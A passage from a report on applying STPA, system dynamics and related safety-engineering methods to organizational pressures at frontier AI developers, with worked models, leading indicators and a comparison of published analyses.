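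She derived the guidewords from accident reports in aviation, energy, manufacturing and medicine, using grounded theory, a method in which researchers build categories from the data instead of choosing them beforehand. For each accident, she drew the control structure, marked every inadequate control action and noted the circumstances that explained, permitted or encouraged each one. She then highlighted the key phrases in these notes and grouped them, stopping when further reports added nothing to the groups. She tested the guidewords on new accidents and found that she used all of them and needed no others.

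The right-hand column of this table applies each guideword to a frontier developer's safety team.

| Guideword | What it covers | A question about the safety team |
|---|---|---|
| History | Experience, education, cultural norms, habits | How many of its past warnings were false alarms? |
| Pressures | Time, schedule, production, politics, incentives, pay | Who loses money if the team asks for another week? |
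| Resources | Staff, money, time | Can the team read everything its tests produce? |
| Safety culture | Values, expectations, incident reporting, workarounds | Which checks do people routinely skip? |
| Tools and interface | Risk assessments, checklists, displays | Does the display distinguish a passed test from one that nobody ran? |
| Communication | Language, procedures, necessary information | Do the executives understand the results they receive? |
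| Training | Formal, informal and on-the-job training | Who teaches new staff to investigate a warning? |
| Human cognition | Risk tolerance, fit between person and task | Does anyone have to watch logs for hours at a time? |
| Human physiology | Sleep, intoxication, physical limits | How long have people been awake when they approve a launch? |

The guidewords overlap on purpose. Time, for example, appears under both pressures and resources, and Stringfellow cares more about finding a cause than about classifying it correctly. An analyst who uses this list in an STPA has to consider pay, politics and habits for each controller, which the basic procedure leaves to the analyst's own experience.

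The list leaves out anything investigators chose not to write in their accident reports, and it does not name competition. An analyst might identify competition by considering "production" or "schedule", but could also stop at the deadline without asking which rival had made it seem urgent.

### The approval behind the Nogales crash

Stringfellow demonstrated SHOW on the loss of a Predator drone that US Customs and Border Protection was using to watch the Mexican border. The pilot's console froze, and he moved to a second console without following the checklist. A control there was in the fuel cutoff position, so the engine stopped. The drone sank below the ground station's line of sight, its backup satellite link shut down, and it crashed near a populated area in Nogales, Arizona.

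Stringfellow examined the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had approved the flights, as well as the pilot, who did not follow a checklist. The FAA had waived the usual proof that the aircraft was airworthy, let the border agency certify its own drone, and allowed flights beyond the line of sight. An analysis of the pilot alone would have missed these decisions.

Using the guidewords, she found several possible reasons. The agency had flown the same route several times without an accident, which may have made the drone look safe. The FAA was under great political pressure to approve the mission quickly for national security. It had no in-house experts to assess such an aircraft, and its application form did not ask for a risk assessment. The missions were classified, and nobody had told the FAA about earlier problems with the drone.

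She noted reports that the FAA's safety culture needed to improve, but added that even a strong culture would not have been enough, because the FAA had too little authority over other government agencies. Similarly, officials at a frontier AI regulator who care a great deal about safety can still approve a dangerous model if they lack experts, depend on the developer's own assessment and their superiors tell them the country needs the model soon.

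The analysis now records the political pressure, but the guideword does not show how it worked. Stringfellow does not identify who applied it or how much would have been too much. She needed causal loop diagrams, a different notation, to show how pressure, resources and past successes affected one another. She also warns that analysts cannot know what people are thinking. An official who wrongly believes a drone is safe can look exactly like one who knows the risk and approves it anyway.

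None of her 12 recommendations would remove the political pressure for a quick answer, but one would make a quick answer harder to give. Outside an immediate crisis, nobody could waive the airworthiness requirement without a risk assessment. Requiring such a document is probably the most practical way for a regulator to deal with an influence that has no controller within reach.

She was more cautious about the border agency and the drone's manufacturer. Waived training requirements, missing spare parts and routine workarounds convinced her that both had unhealthy safety cultures. The accident report did not explain why, so she recommended an investigation and said that any explanation before it would be speculation.

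### SHOW compared with HFACS and AcciMap

Stringfellow also compared SHOW with three other methods, including HFACS and AcciMap, the two most common in the accident studies described earlier. Other researchers had already analyzed the Nogales crash with HFACS and traced the pilot's mistake to the poor design of his controls, but they did not examine the FAA's approval. In her view, HFACS gave them no reason to, because it starts from the unsafe acts that led to the crash.

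She also objects that HFACS stops too early. One of its findings at Nogales was complacency in the supervision of maintenance. In SHOW, the poor supervision is an inadequate control action, so the analyst then asks whether the agency had too few staff or little interest in work that produced no visible gain in security. She makes a similar complaint about AcciMap, citing a map of a different accident that listed national transport policy as a factor without explaining the reasons for that policy.

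SHOW takes more skill and time to use than HFACS, which has ready-made categories that novices can apply. SHOW also has no fixed stopping point, and Stringfellow concedes that this can allow hindsight bias and let analysts stop wherever is convenient.

She compared the methods by argument rather than by trial, and one of them was her own. She rejected counting the factors each method finds, because one method may list as a single factor what another lists as five. She left the verdict to the engineers who would use SHOW. Independent teams could test the method by analyzing the same organization with and without the guidewords, then asking its staff which of the resulting causes are real.

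### Influences that develop slowly

*Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (Montes, 2016) adopts several of Stringfellow's guidewords and adds the dimension of time. Montes, a US Air Force officer, studied the safety of test flights. Analysts in his field usually model one phase of work, such as a single flight of a few hours. But the pilot's behaviour also depends on training, policies and habits that took years to develop, which a diagram of the flight does not show.

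Montes calls them influences, using the word more narrowly than this report has so far, to mean controls and constraints on behaviour that evolve outside the time scale of the phase. At a frontier developer, the phase might be the last two days before a launch. The promotion system, the test team's habits and the memory of the previous launch would all be influences on it.

He divides influences into explicit ones, which somebody has written down, and tacit ones, which people learn by association. He gives the example of an assembly line with an unpopular feature on its computer display. The company could send a letter telling workers not to use the feature. The workers could also complain about it over lunch until hardly anyone uses it, which has much the same result but, unlike the letter, has no author or date.

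Drawing loosely on Schein's levels, Montes distinguishes four types that develop slowly. The examples here are for a frontier developer.

| Type | Explicit | Tacit |
|---|---|---|
| Societal culture | None, since people absorb it from their upbringing | Reluctance to contradict a senior colleague in public |
| Organizational culture | A mission statement | A belief that the company is more careful than its rivals |
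| Behavioural standards | A rule that anyone may ask to pause a launch | The memory that the last person to ask got duller work |
| Rules and techniques | A procedure for investigating warnings | A shortcut for clearing them |

A fifth type, settings and configurations, covers temporary matters such as a special objective for one day or a switch the last crew left in the wrong position. At a frontier developer, the equivalent would be a monitor that someone turned off for a test and forgot to turn back on.

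According to Montes, influences would appear as ordinary controls and communications if the analyst drew the whole organization. That is true of the letter, because whoever signed it had authority over the workers. It is less convincing for the lunch, because nobody at the table has authority over the others or is trying to achieve a goal. The conversation therefore fails Leveson and Thomas's test for control, however large the diagram is. The time scale doesn't explain why gossip is missing from the diagram of a company, although it does explain why a training programme is missing from the diagram of a flight.

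An analyst could still draw the gossip as communication between equals. Montes advises including informal relationships in the control structure. A two-way arrow between a developer's evaluators and its product engineers, labelled "talk about past launches", would prompt useful questions in step four. For example, the evaluators may have heard that the company dismissed someone for delaying a release, when she actually left for another job. The executives could correct that story if they knew people were telling it.

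### Mapping the written rules

Montes designed an Explicit-Influence Map, which charts the policies, standards, training and temporary notices that reach front-line staff, from rules for the whole Air Force down to the briefing before a single flight. Readers can use it to look for gaps, duplicates and conflicting rules.

The map can also help people follow how a lesson spreads. After a fatal F-22 crash at Edwards Air Force Base in 2009, temporary notices limited how steeply test pilots could dive. These limits later became part of the permanent rules for test flights. Meanwhile, testers had worked out a better measure, the number of seconds a pilot has left to pull out of a dive, and it eventually replaced the angle limits in the rules.

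A similar map of a frontier developer could show, from the documents alone, where its release policy conflicts with its bonus plan.

The control structure diagram leaves out unwritten influences, but it can still help to locate them. Where people regularly depart from a written rule, something unwritten is probably guiding them. A developer could compare its test procedure with the logs of the tests people actually ran, and ask about the differences.

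Montes considers experienced insiders essential for explaining those differences. An outside analyst may find only the explicit influences. But insiders may no longer notice the assumptions they share, and they have the most to lose by describing a norm against speaking up. Anonymity makes them less afraid to describe such a norm, but it doesn't help them notice shared assumptions. Recent recruits may be better at noticing these assumptions because they have just had to learn them, and former employees may be freer to discuss them.

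### A survey of test professionals

Montes tested his approach to safety planning at Edwards on a project involving an autonomous wingman for a piloted aircraft. Students at the test pilot school had written a traditional safety plan for the project. He wrote a second plan based on STPA and surveyed test professionals to compare the two. Twelve people attended a briefing of about an hour and had half an hour to review the plans and ask questions. Eight completed the survey, including three of the students.

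When asked to choose one plan, six of the eight found the STPA plan easier to understand, seven found it more informative, and seven thought it would be easier to put into practice. Nine of the twenty detailed questions that followed showed a statistically detectable preference, all in favour of STPA, particularly for making hazards clear and for tracing safety measures back to them. Montes estimates that an STPA plan takes about four times as long to write, though this one also contained more than four times as many safety measures.

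Eight people are too few to support a firm conclusion. If they had each chosen by tossing a coin, a split of seven to one or wider would still occur about 7 percent of the time. Montes's test gave a figure below 5 percent, but it is an approximation that is unreliable for such small groups. The respondents were volunteers who knew that he had written the STPA plan, and most of the briefing explained his method. However, none of the three students preferred their own plan on any question, which is hard to explain by familiarity.

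The survey questions were about how clear, informative and practical the two plans were. They did not test whether the guidance on influences had helped anyone find a norm or habit they would otherwise have missed, although the STPA plan used the category to sort some of its safety measures. Montes's other worked example was a procedure for aircraft changing altitude over the ocean, and he described the influences in it as notional. Neither exercise shows that an analyst can use the guidance to discover a tacit influence in a real organization.

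### Whether a company can engineer its culture

An analyst who finds a harmful norm has to recommend something, but researchers disagree about what a company can change. Reason says they disagree over whether culture is something an organization "has" or something it "is". In the first view, managers can alter the culture by introducing new practices, while in the second it emerges from the beliefs of all the members and no manager controls it. Reason favors the first view, as does Stringfellow. The National Academies take the second and regard culture as difficult to change deliberately.

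Reason agrees with the anthropologist Geert Hofstede that adults' shared values rarely change according to anyone's plan. Practices are easier to change, and he argues that they are the main influence on an organization's culture. A company that wants people to report mistakes should protect them from punishment as far as it can, keep their names confidential, and separate the staff who collect reports from those who can discipline anyone. It should also make reporting easy and quickly tell people what came of their reports.

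Two aviation reporting schemes support his argument. NASA's system, which offers pilots limited protection from penalties, received about 400 reports a month at first and more than 2,000 a month by the mid-1990s. At British Airways, reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995. Reports that the airline classed as severe or high-risk fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995, so the growth did not simply reflect more danger. The figures show that practices can change what people report, whether or not anyone's values changed.

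Reason's broader claim for culture is weaker. In 1995, a passenger's chance of being in a fatal accident ranged from 1 in 260,000 on the worst airlines to 1 in 11 million on the best, a 42-fold difference. He attributes most of the gap to safety culture, because airlines fly similar aircraft with similarly trained crews. He infers this by elimination and doesn't measure any airline's culture, so "culture" here may include many other differences between airlines.

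Myers, Nyce and Dekker object to this kind of use in *Setting culture apart* (2014). They would restrict the word "culture" to meanings, norms, beliefs and values, and keep it separate from what people do and how an organization distributes power. If culture means "the way we do things around here", it includes the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

Myers and colleagues' main example is hospital training programmes that encourage junior members of a surgical team to question the surgeon. The programmes treat silence as a matter of attitudes and communication, but they don't change the fact that junior doctors need letters of recommendation from senior surgeons. Myers and colleagues suspect that safety researchers turned to culture partly because power and status are harder to deal with.

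They also doubt that culture can directly cause anything. The National Academies cite several meta-analyses that link stronger safety cultures to safer behaviour and fewer accidents, so the concept does seem to capture something that matters. But accidents also change what employees think of their company, so the influence can run in both directions. An analyst can avoid much of the problem by writing down a particular belief, who holds it and how they learned it, instead of using the word "culture".

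The separation that Myers and colleagues want suits STPA well. The surgeon's power over a junior doctor's career belongs in the control structure, because writing a reference is a control action. The junior doctor's silence is missing feedback. One possible cause of the silence is the belief that juniors should not question surgeons, and another is fear of a bad reference. A frontier developer could make the same mistake as the hospitals if it trained its safety researchers to speak up while the product head continued to write their performance reviews. Having someone else write the reviews would probably help more than the training.

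Reason's practices fit the same scheme, because a manager can introduce them and an analyst can examine them in step three. For example, a developer might promise not to punish staff who report safety problems. The promise might not cover contractors, who may run many of the tests. It might come only after a public scandal, when people have already learned to keep quiet, or lapse when a report embarrasses an executive. Reason warns that a single case of discipline can stop the flow of useful reports.

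## Pressures that weaken safeguards over time

A promise to protect staff who report safety problems can weaken without anyone deciding to withdraw it. An executive makes one exception, then a second, and two years later nobody relies on the promise. A control structure drawn at the start would include the promise, and one drawn two years later might too. An analyst who works from a single diagram can easily miss gradual change as a cause.

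In Walkerton, Canada, contaminated drinking water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007) diagrams the control structure for the town's water as designed and as it stood at the time of the accident. The first diagram includes a government testing laboratory. The government later closed it, and the private companies that took over the testing had no duty to report bacterial contamination to the ministries. An STPA based on the first diagram would have relied on feedback that had stopped by the time people fell ill.

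### Drift towards the boundary

The best-known account of such changes is Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), which describes work as movement within a space with three boundaries. Past the first, the organization fails economically; past the second, staff have more work than they will accept; and past the third, the work is no longer safe. Within these boundaries, people have some freedom in how they do their jobs, and they keep trying small variations.

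Managers press for lower cost, and workers discover which methods take less effort. Both pressures push these variations away from the first two boundaries and towards the third. At a frontier developer, an evaluator might save a day by reusing the previous model's test questions. Nothing bad happens, so the shorter method becomes normal, and the next person looks for another way to save time.

People seldom notice how close they are to the third boundary, because hazardous systems usually have several layers of defence. If one layer weakens, the others hold, so the change has no visible effect. How far one department can safely go also depends on what other departments have already done. Before a ferry capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, separate groups had added equipment to the ship, allowed too many passengers and overloaded trucks, and put the crew under time pressure. None of them could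 see the combined effect on the ship's stability. Rasmussen concludes that if the final mistake had not happened, another would probably have triggered the accident later.

Competition can weaken the controllers too. In Rasmussen's account of tanker and ferry accidents, the depressed shipping market of the 1980s neutralized the underwriters and national administrations that were supposed to keep ships safe. A control structure diagram would still have included them. An analyst should therefore check, for example, whether an AI company's outside auditor can afford to lose that company as a customer.

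Rasmussen considers three remedies. A wider safety margin tends to disappear as people adapt to it, as drivers may adapt to better brakes. A safety campaign counters the pressure to cut costs only while it continues. He prefers making the boundary of safe operation visible and letting people practise working near it. This approach works better for a written minimum test period than for an AI model's dangerous capabilities, which may be unknown until testing is done.

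His evidence comes from accidents such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge, so it has the same selection and hindsight problems as the inquiries described earlier. His diagram has no units, so it is more useful for raising questions than for measuring how close a company is to an accident.

Leveson adopted the idea of migration in STAMP, which treats a system as continually adapting. A full STAMP analysis is supposed to model both the control structure and the pressures that degrade it, but the four basic steps of STPA don't model those pressures. In *A Hybrid Approach to the Creation of Dynamic Risk Management Models*, Dulac, Owens and colleagues explain that a static analysis can find missing controls and feedback but isn't enough for risks that depend on time, so they add system dynamics.

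### Loops, stocks and flows

Jay Forrester created system dynamics at MIT in the 1950s to study how systems change through feedback. Its simplest version is a causal loop diagram, in which arrows join variables. A plus sign on an arrow means the two variables move in the same direction, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions.

If the arrows lead back to where they started, they form a loop. A loop with zero or an even number of minus signs is reinforcing. For example, a respected safety team attracts good recruits, who do good work, which earns the team more respect. The same loop can run downwards once the team starts to lose respect. A loop with an odd number of minus signs is balancing, which means it resists change. For example, a growing backlog of tests leads to overtime, which shrinks the backlog.

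Delays make balancing loops harder to manage. In *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, Marais and Leveson give the example of a helmsman who turns the rudder, sees no response and turns it further. When the heavy ship finally responds, it swings towards the other side of the channel.

To calculate how fast any of this happens, the analyst needs stocks and flows. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, like water in a bath, and a flow is the rate at which it fills or drains. Dulac and colleagues teach the idea with news spreading among 100 people. Suppose the news is a story that a colleague lost her job for delaying a release, and one person knows it. If each employee talks to one other at random each week, the flow is

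new listeners per week = people who know × people who don't ÷ 100

One person hears the story in the first week, but about 15 people know it after four weeks, 72 after seven and nearly everybody after nine. The story has no controller, so it can't be a control action, but a stock-and-flow model can include it.

### Two quiet years at a developer

A slightly larger model can show how a safety team shrinks after a period without incidents. The numbers here are invented for illustration. The model has three quantities:

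- *R* is the risk that executives perceive, which starts at 1 just after an incident and falls by 5 percent in each month without another
- *S* is the number of safety staff, which starts at 40
- *H* is the chance of a serious incident in a given month, which is 1 percent with 40 staff and doubles if the staff halves

The executives want 40 × *R* safety staff. They close a quarter of the gap between the actual and desired number each month, mostly by not replacing people who leave. The equations are:

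*R*(next month) = 0.95 × *R*

*S*(next month) = *S* + 0.25 × (40*R* − *S*)

*H* = 1% × 40 ÷ *S*

| Month | Perceived risk | Safety staff | Chance of an incident that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 40 | 1.0% |
| 6 | 0.74 | 35 | 1.1% |
| 12 | 0.54 | 27 | 1.5% |
| 18 | 0.40 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 24 | 0.29 | 15 | 2.7% |

After two years, the executives perceive the risk as less than a third of what it originally was, while the actual risk has almost tripled. The team never loses more than 1.5 people in a month. An analyst using STPA could record "the executives do not replace safety staff" as an unsafe control action, but would struggle to identify the month when it became unsafe.

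The executives are also learning very little from the months without an incident, because two years without one are almost as likely with the shrinking team as with a safer, full team. The chance of 24 months without an incident is 68 percent with the shrinking team and would be 79 percent with a full team throughout.

An incident would correct the executives' view, but slowly. If one happens at month 24 and perceived risk returns to 1, staffing climbs to about 30 people over six months, then begins to fall again as the memory of the incident fades. Staffing affects incidents, which affect perceived risk, which in turn affects staffing. This is a balancing loop, but its only feedback comes from the incidents that the staff are there to prevent.

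A minimum staffing rule interrupts this process. If the executives can't let the team fall below 35 people, the monthly chance of an incident never rises above 1.14 percent, however safe they feel. The model doesn't account for the company's AI models becoming more capable, which could make even 40 people too few.

### Simulating NASA after *Columbia*

Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005), in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, built much larger models of this kind. They began with a causal loop diagram of the space shuttle programme before the *Columbia* accident. Pressure to perform led to more launches, and meeting the target raised expectations, which increased the pressure. Budget cuts and launch pressure reduced the priority of safety work. Each problem engineers fixed also made the programme look safer, and the resulting complacency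 reduced safety work further.

When the team turned this diagram into a simple simulation, risk rose unnoticed, fell after safety efforts recovered, and rose again. They concluded that NASA should examine safety most carefully when the programme seems most successful.

A more detailed version combined nine smaller models, covering subjects such as launch rate, maintenance, staffing and learning from incidents. Performance pressure came from managers' expectations, schedules, budgets and the backlog of launches. The team represented culture through several variables, such as the priority of safety, employees' fear of reporting problems, the risk engineers perceived, and how often managers waived a requirement.

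NASA then asked the team to examine its new Independent Technical Authority, a group of engineers with power over safety-related technical decisions and a separate budget. The team combined the simulation with an early form of STPA. They listed the ways the authority could go wrong: it could approve unsafe decisions, block safe ones, take too long, or decide well without affecting what NASA built. They then applied these to each part of the organization and identified 250 risks, about three quarters of which corresponded to variables in the simulation.

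The team ran the simulation 200 times, randomly varying the authority's characteristics by up to 30 percent in either direction. In more than 75 percent of runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time, although complacency slowly weakened it. In the other runs, it gained influence quickly and then collapsed. Accidents eventually led to more safety funding, but by then the authority had lost too much credibility to use it well.

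The analysis also found a way for pressure to get around the new arrangement. NASA had protected the authority's senior engineers from project budgets and schedules, but not the "trusted agents" who worked for them and also worked on the projects they were checking. A frontier developer could have the same problem if its independent safety board relied on analysis from people whose managers were trying to launch the product.

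### When more pressure saves no time

The 2007 study covered the development of new spacecraft. The team interviewed 44 NASA employees and used their answers to build and correct the model. They made schedule pressure a number:

pressure = *K* × (planned share of work completed − actual share completed)

*K* describes how strongly managers react to a delay. If a project should be 50 percent complete but has reached only 45 percent, the gap is 0.05. Managers with a *K* of 10 apply a pressure of 0.5, while those with a *K* of zero apply none.

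Raising *K* from 0 to 10 changed the completion time by less than 2 percent but made the finished system much less safe. Pressure made people work faster at first, but it also exhausted them, and they made mistakes that somebody had to correct. Managers under pressure also gave safety analysis a lower priority, so its results came too late to influence the design. Giving safety a high priority from the start lowered the total cost because less work had to be redone.

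This result may not carry over to an AI company. Spacecraft engineers have to correct many mistakes before launch, so they lose some of the time they save by rushing. An AI developer can release a model and fix some of its faults afterward, so cutting a safety test may bring the release forward.

The method for tracing pressure is easier to reuse. *A Hybrid Approach* marks on the control structure where each pressure enters and how it travels. Pressure on resources, for example, starts with Congress and the White House, passes through NASA's leadership to programme managers, and spreads to engineering, safety work and outside contractors. An analyst could trace investors' expectations at a frontier developer in the same way, through the board and executives to the safety team. Unlike the basic steps of STPA, this procedure requires the analyst to look for pressure.

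### Patterns that recur

Models of this size take a lot of work, so Marais and Leveson propose safety archetypes, small loop diagrams of common ways that safety declines. An analyst can compare them with an organization before building a model. The right-hand column gives examples for a frontier developer.

| Pattern | How it works | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Few accidents lead to less oversight, and the risk rises later | Executives shrink the safety team after two quiet years |
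| Eroding goals | People lower a safety goal they have missed, which makes the next reduction easier | A 30-day test period becomes 28 days, then 26 |
| Side effects of a fix | Punishing mistakes leads people to hide them | Staff stop recording failed tests |
| Fixing symptoms | Repairing one fault removes the urge to look for its cause | Engineers block one jailbreak but keep the training method that allowed it |
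| Rewarding silence | A reward for few incidents reduces reports instead of incidents | A team earns a bonus for a month without safety alerts |
| Lagging understanding | Technology advances faster than knowledge of its dangers | Models gain abilities that no existing test covers |

Aviation provides some evidence for the third pattern. When the Federal Aviation Administration gave pilots immunity for reporting near-collisions, the number of reports tripled, and when it withdrew the immunity, the number fell to about a sixth. A company that measured safety by counting reports would have mistaken that drop for an improvement.

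Marais and Leveson also suggest remedies. A company can resist the erosion of its goals by tying them to a standard that an outside body sets and enforces. It can resist complacency by basing oversight on the long-term trend in risk instead of the number of recent accidents. Neither is easy for a frontier developer, because outside standards are still rudimentary and the risk of a rare disaster is hard to measure.

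Another pattern they suggest is that eliminating every small incident can make a system less safe, because people lose their awareness of danger. But they are writing about systems with fewer than one disaster in ten million events, such as the safest forms of transport. Nobody has shown that frontier AI is close to that safe, so a developer can't use this argument to justify leaving known faults alone.

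### How well the models have been tested

The NASA teams tested whether their models were consistent and plausible. In the 2005 study, they disconnected feedback loops to see whether each part behaved sensibly alone. For example, safety funding should stay constant when there is no budget or schedule pressure. In the 2007 study, interviewees reviewed parts of the model in 38 of 41 interviews, and someone who had not helped build it tried extreme values to find errors.

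These tests are useful, but they don't show that the models can predict accidents. Dulac and colleagues wrote in 2005 that the proposed warning signs still needed evaluation on the real system. Their later paper describes the parts of the model as "semi-validated". The 2007 report warns against relying on exact numbers. Its main safety score is only for comparing simulated runs, and twice the score does not mean half as many accidents.

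The assumptions also determine many of the results. In the 2007 model, safety work saves money largely because the team assumed that late safety work causes rework. That may well be true of spacecraft, but the simulation is not independent evidence for it. The team also assumed that civil servants cost less than contractors, which some NASA employees disagreed with.

Researchers still combine these methods. According to MIT, Brower's CAST study of naval shipyards includes a system dynamics model that shows a "capability trap", in which shortages of people and resources lead to further shortages. A busy organization has no time for the training and repairs that would make it less busy. A fair test of any such model would fix its equations in advance and compare its forecasts with several years of data. Safety staffing would be a good place to start, since headcounts provide far more frequent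 data than disasters do.

### Ordinary variation

A company may also have an accident without any steady decline, because several small variations happen to coincide. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, focuses mainly on such coincidences. Its basic unit is a function, meaning something people or machines do, such as testing a model or approving a release.

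The analyst describes each function by its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and available time. The output of one function can affect any of these aspects in another. The analyst then asks how each output normally varies, for example by being late or imprecise, and how these variations might strengthen one another.

Suppose a safety team receives the final version of a model a day late. An evaluator shortens one test to finish on time. A colleague hurrying to summarize the results reuses last month's wording, which describes the full test. An executive reads the summary between two meetings and approves the release. Each of these events is common, but together they put a model on the market with a capability nobody has tested.

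A deadline is easy to include in FRAM because time is one aspect of every function. The analyst doesn't have to decide whether whoever set the deadline has authority over the evaluator. But FRAM has no equivalent of STPA's four types of unsafe control action, so it is less useful for turning the findings into rules for particular decision-makers.

Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, classifies FRAM as a linear chain-of-events model, the type STAMP was meant to replace. The book-length paper mainly attacks Safety-II, Hollnagel's wider approach, which studies why work usually goes well. She argues that he misrepresents what safety engineers do, offers almost no examples, and concentrates on human operators although resilience has to be built into the whole system.

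Hollnagel and other supporters of FRAM deny that it is linear. The functions have no fixed order, their outputs can loop back, and an accident can result from a combination of variations, none of which is the cause on its own. They seem to be right about the method, although an analyst who follows only one path through the diagram will still end up with a chain. Leveson's point about operators is a better guide to using FRAM well. An analyst whose diagram includes the evaluator's work but omits "set the launch date" and "approve the safety budget" would blame the evaluator for pressures that began elsewhere.

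### Three warning signs for a frontier developer

STPA uses leading indicators to detect gradual change. These are warning signs of the kind suggested earlier for Anthropic's computing contracts. Leveson's *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators* proposes deriving these from a STAMP model of the particular system, whereas most other approaches rely on general numerical measures.

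Here are three possible indicators. The thresholds are illustrative, and a company would have to set its own.

| Pressure | Assumption | Warning threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | The safety team has 30 working days with the final version of each model | Fewer than 24 days for any launch | The board must approve the launch after seeing which tests the team left out |
| Complacency and budget cuts | The safety team has at least 40 people | Fewer than 36 people | The company replaces every leaver and repeats the staffing analysis |
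| A norm against raising problems | Staff report at least 90 percent of the serious faults they see | Staff report fewer than 8 of 10 faults that auditors planted that quarter | Someone outside the product team interviews staff and reviews their managers' recent decisions |

For the first indicator, each launch must be compared with the original 30 days, not with the previous launch. If the company allows 28 days for one model, then 26, 24 and 22 for the next three, each reduction is less than 10 percent, but by the fourth launch the team has lost more than a quarter of its time.

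The second would have worked in the small model of the shrinking team. Staffing falls below 36 in the sixth month, when the monthly chance of an incident has risen only from 1.0 to 1.1 percent. If the company had waited for its executives to feel worried, it would have acted only after the incident. The figure of 40 also needs regular review, since a company that trains more capable models may need a larger team.

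The third indicator takes more work, but counting ordinary reports would not be enough, because a month without reports could mean either that there were no faults or that everyone was afraid to mention them. To tell the difference, auditors would plant a known number of faults in copies of test records and count how many were reported. They would remove the faults before anybody used the records to approve a release.

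Ten faults a quarter are enough to detect a large change. If staff report 90 percent of faults on average, they will fall below the threshold by chance in about 7 percent of quarters. If a new norm of silence reduces reporting to 50 percent, the test will detect it about 95 percent of the time. A decline from 90 to 80 percent would be much harder to detect, so the auditors should also add up the results over a year.

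In NASA's simulations, the number of waived safety requirements rose only after risk had begun to climb, so it was a poor early warning. The number of problems under investigation was a better indicator because it rose at the same time as risk. Investigators kept up at first, but as their workload grew they cut corners, and their weaker repairs allowed more problems to occur. A frontier developer could look for a similar backlog by tracking how many investigations stay open for more than a month.

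Any of these measures can stop being useful if managers earn a bonus for meeting its threshold. They might give the safety team an unfinished model on day one so that the team nominally gets its 30 days, or transfer people into the team who do no safety work. The auditors should therefore check what the team received and what its members did, and somebody other than the launch managers should have the authority to change the thresholds.

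## What published STPA analyses of AI organizations include

Since 2024, researchers have published several analyses that apply STPA or a related method to AI systems and the organizations around them. Most mention deadlines, money or habits, usually as reasons for a bad decision, but they rarely include the boards, investors or rivals that create those pressures.

### Five studies compared

Three of the studies concern advanced AI in general. Carlucci and colleagues analyze a generic frontier developer whose engineers use an AI coding agent. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, by Steve Barrett and colleagues, analyzes a person in charge of a system that contains AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, by Simon Mylius, analyzes an AI company that uses a language model for its own research.

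Two more analyses deal with particular products. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) covers a sepsis alert for premature babies, an automated insulin pump and the image generators that some artists use for storyboards. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), the most recent study, covers a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare.

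The table covers the main text of each paper and, for Carlucci and colleagues, the complete list of loss scenarios. They used three methods, and each has its own row. A dash means the analysis does not mention the influence.

| Analysis | System boundary | Highest controller | Money and deadlines | Competitors | Norms and habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlucci and colleagues, STPA | The developer | Safety and security oversight team | Loss scenario | — | Loss scenarios |
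| Carlucci and colleagues, STECA | The developer | Executive-level safety officer | — | — | — |
| Carlucci and colleagues, FRAM | The developer | None, since FRAM has no hierarchy of control | Source of variation | — | Source of variation |
| Barrett and colleagues | One human controller and a system containing AI | That person | Loss scenarios | Loss scenarios | Loss scenarios |
| Rismani and colleagues | Parts of the development and use of three products | Differs across nine diagrams | Unsafe control actions and loss scenarios | — | Discussion of the results |
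| de Troya and colleagues | A city's welfare tool and the bodies that govern it | The Dutch Senate | Loss scenario | — | Loss scenario |
| Mylius | The AI company | Teams inside the company | Loss scenario | Loss scenario | — |

None of the analyses includes informal communication among staff, such as a story about what happened to someone who delayed a release. Rismani and colleagues come closest by including miscommunication between teams, but they mean safety requirements that arrive late or incomplete.

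### Where the analysts drew the boundary

The three-controller STPA by Carlucci and colleagues has no executive or board above the safety and security oversight team, so nobody in the diagram can cut the team's budget, change its priorities or overrule it. An analyst using this diagram could examine a late decision by the team, but not the decision that left the team understaffed.

The same analysis does include investors' interests in its first step, where "Loss of revenue or shareholder value" is one of six losses, along with loss of human control over the company's code. But shareholders have no way to act on the company in the analysis, so it can treat a fall in revenue as a harm to prevent but not as a threat that makes executives hurry.

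Barrett and colleagues limited their detailed analysis to one human controller during the operation of an AI system. They first sketched how managers, executives, regulators and courts can form layers above that person, and how separate systems can affect one another. In the detailed analysis, they mention the higher layers only to note that they influence which safety constraints the controller adopts. They list systems with no single controller, such as competing developers without a common regulator, among the cases they have not fully addressed.

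Mylius drew his system boundary at the edge of the company but suggests that a broader STPA could include senior leaders, regulators, and suppliers of computing power, because all of them could act in an emergency in ways that change how much harm it causes. Some would also matter well before an emergency, since a supplier that expects a large payment next month can affect a release decision.

*STPA Analysis of Frontier AI as a Sociotechnical System*, a chapter on a personal website, applies STPA to the global political economy of frontier AI. It includes 14 controllers and 26 control actions, so STPA's notation can evidently describe systems much larger than a single company.

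An analysis with a wide boundary may examine each unsafe control action in less depth. The global analysis lists 65 unsafe control actions and nine loss scenarios, about one scenario for every seven unsafe control actions. Carlucci and colleagues list 22 unsafe control actions and at first generated about 250 scenarios, roughly 11 for each. The comparison is rough because one scenario in the global analysis may connect several unsafe control actions, and because Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate theirs. Still, a team with a fixed amount of time has to choose between tracing a pressure far up the hierarchy and examining each decision closely.

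### Control actions with no named owner

Carlucci and colleagues analyzed higher levels of the company with a second method, System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which Fleming developed at MIT in 2015. STECA is for systems that exist only as a plan. The analyst builds a control structure from a document describing how people intend to run the system, then checks whether each control loop is complete, whether somebody has each safety responsibility, and whether the controllers coordinate with one another.

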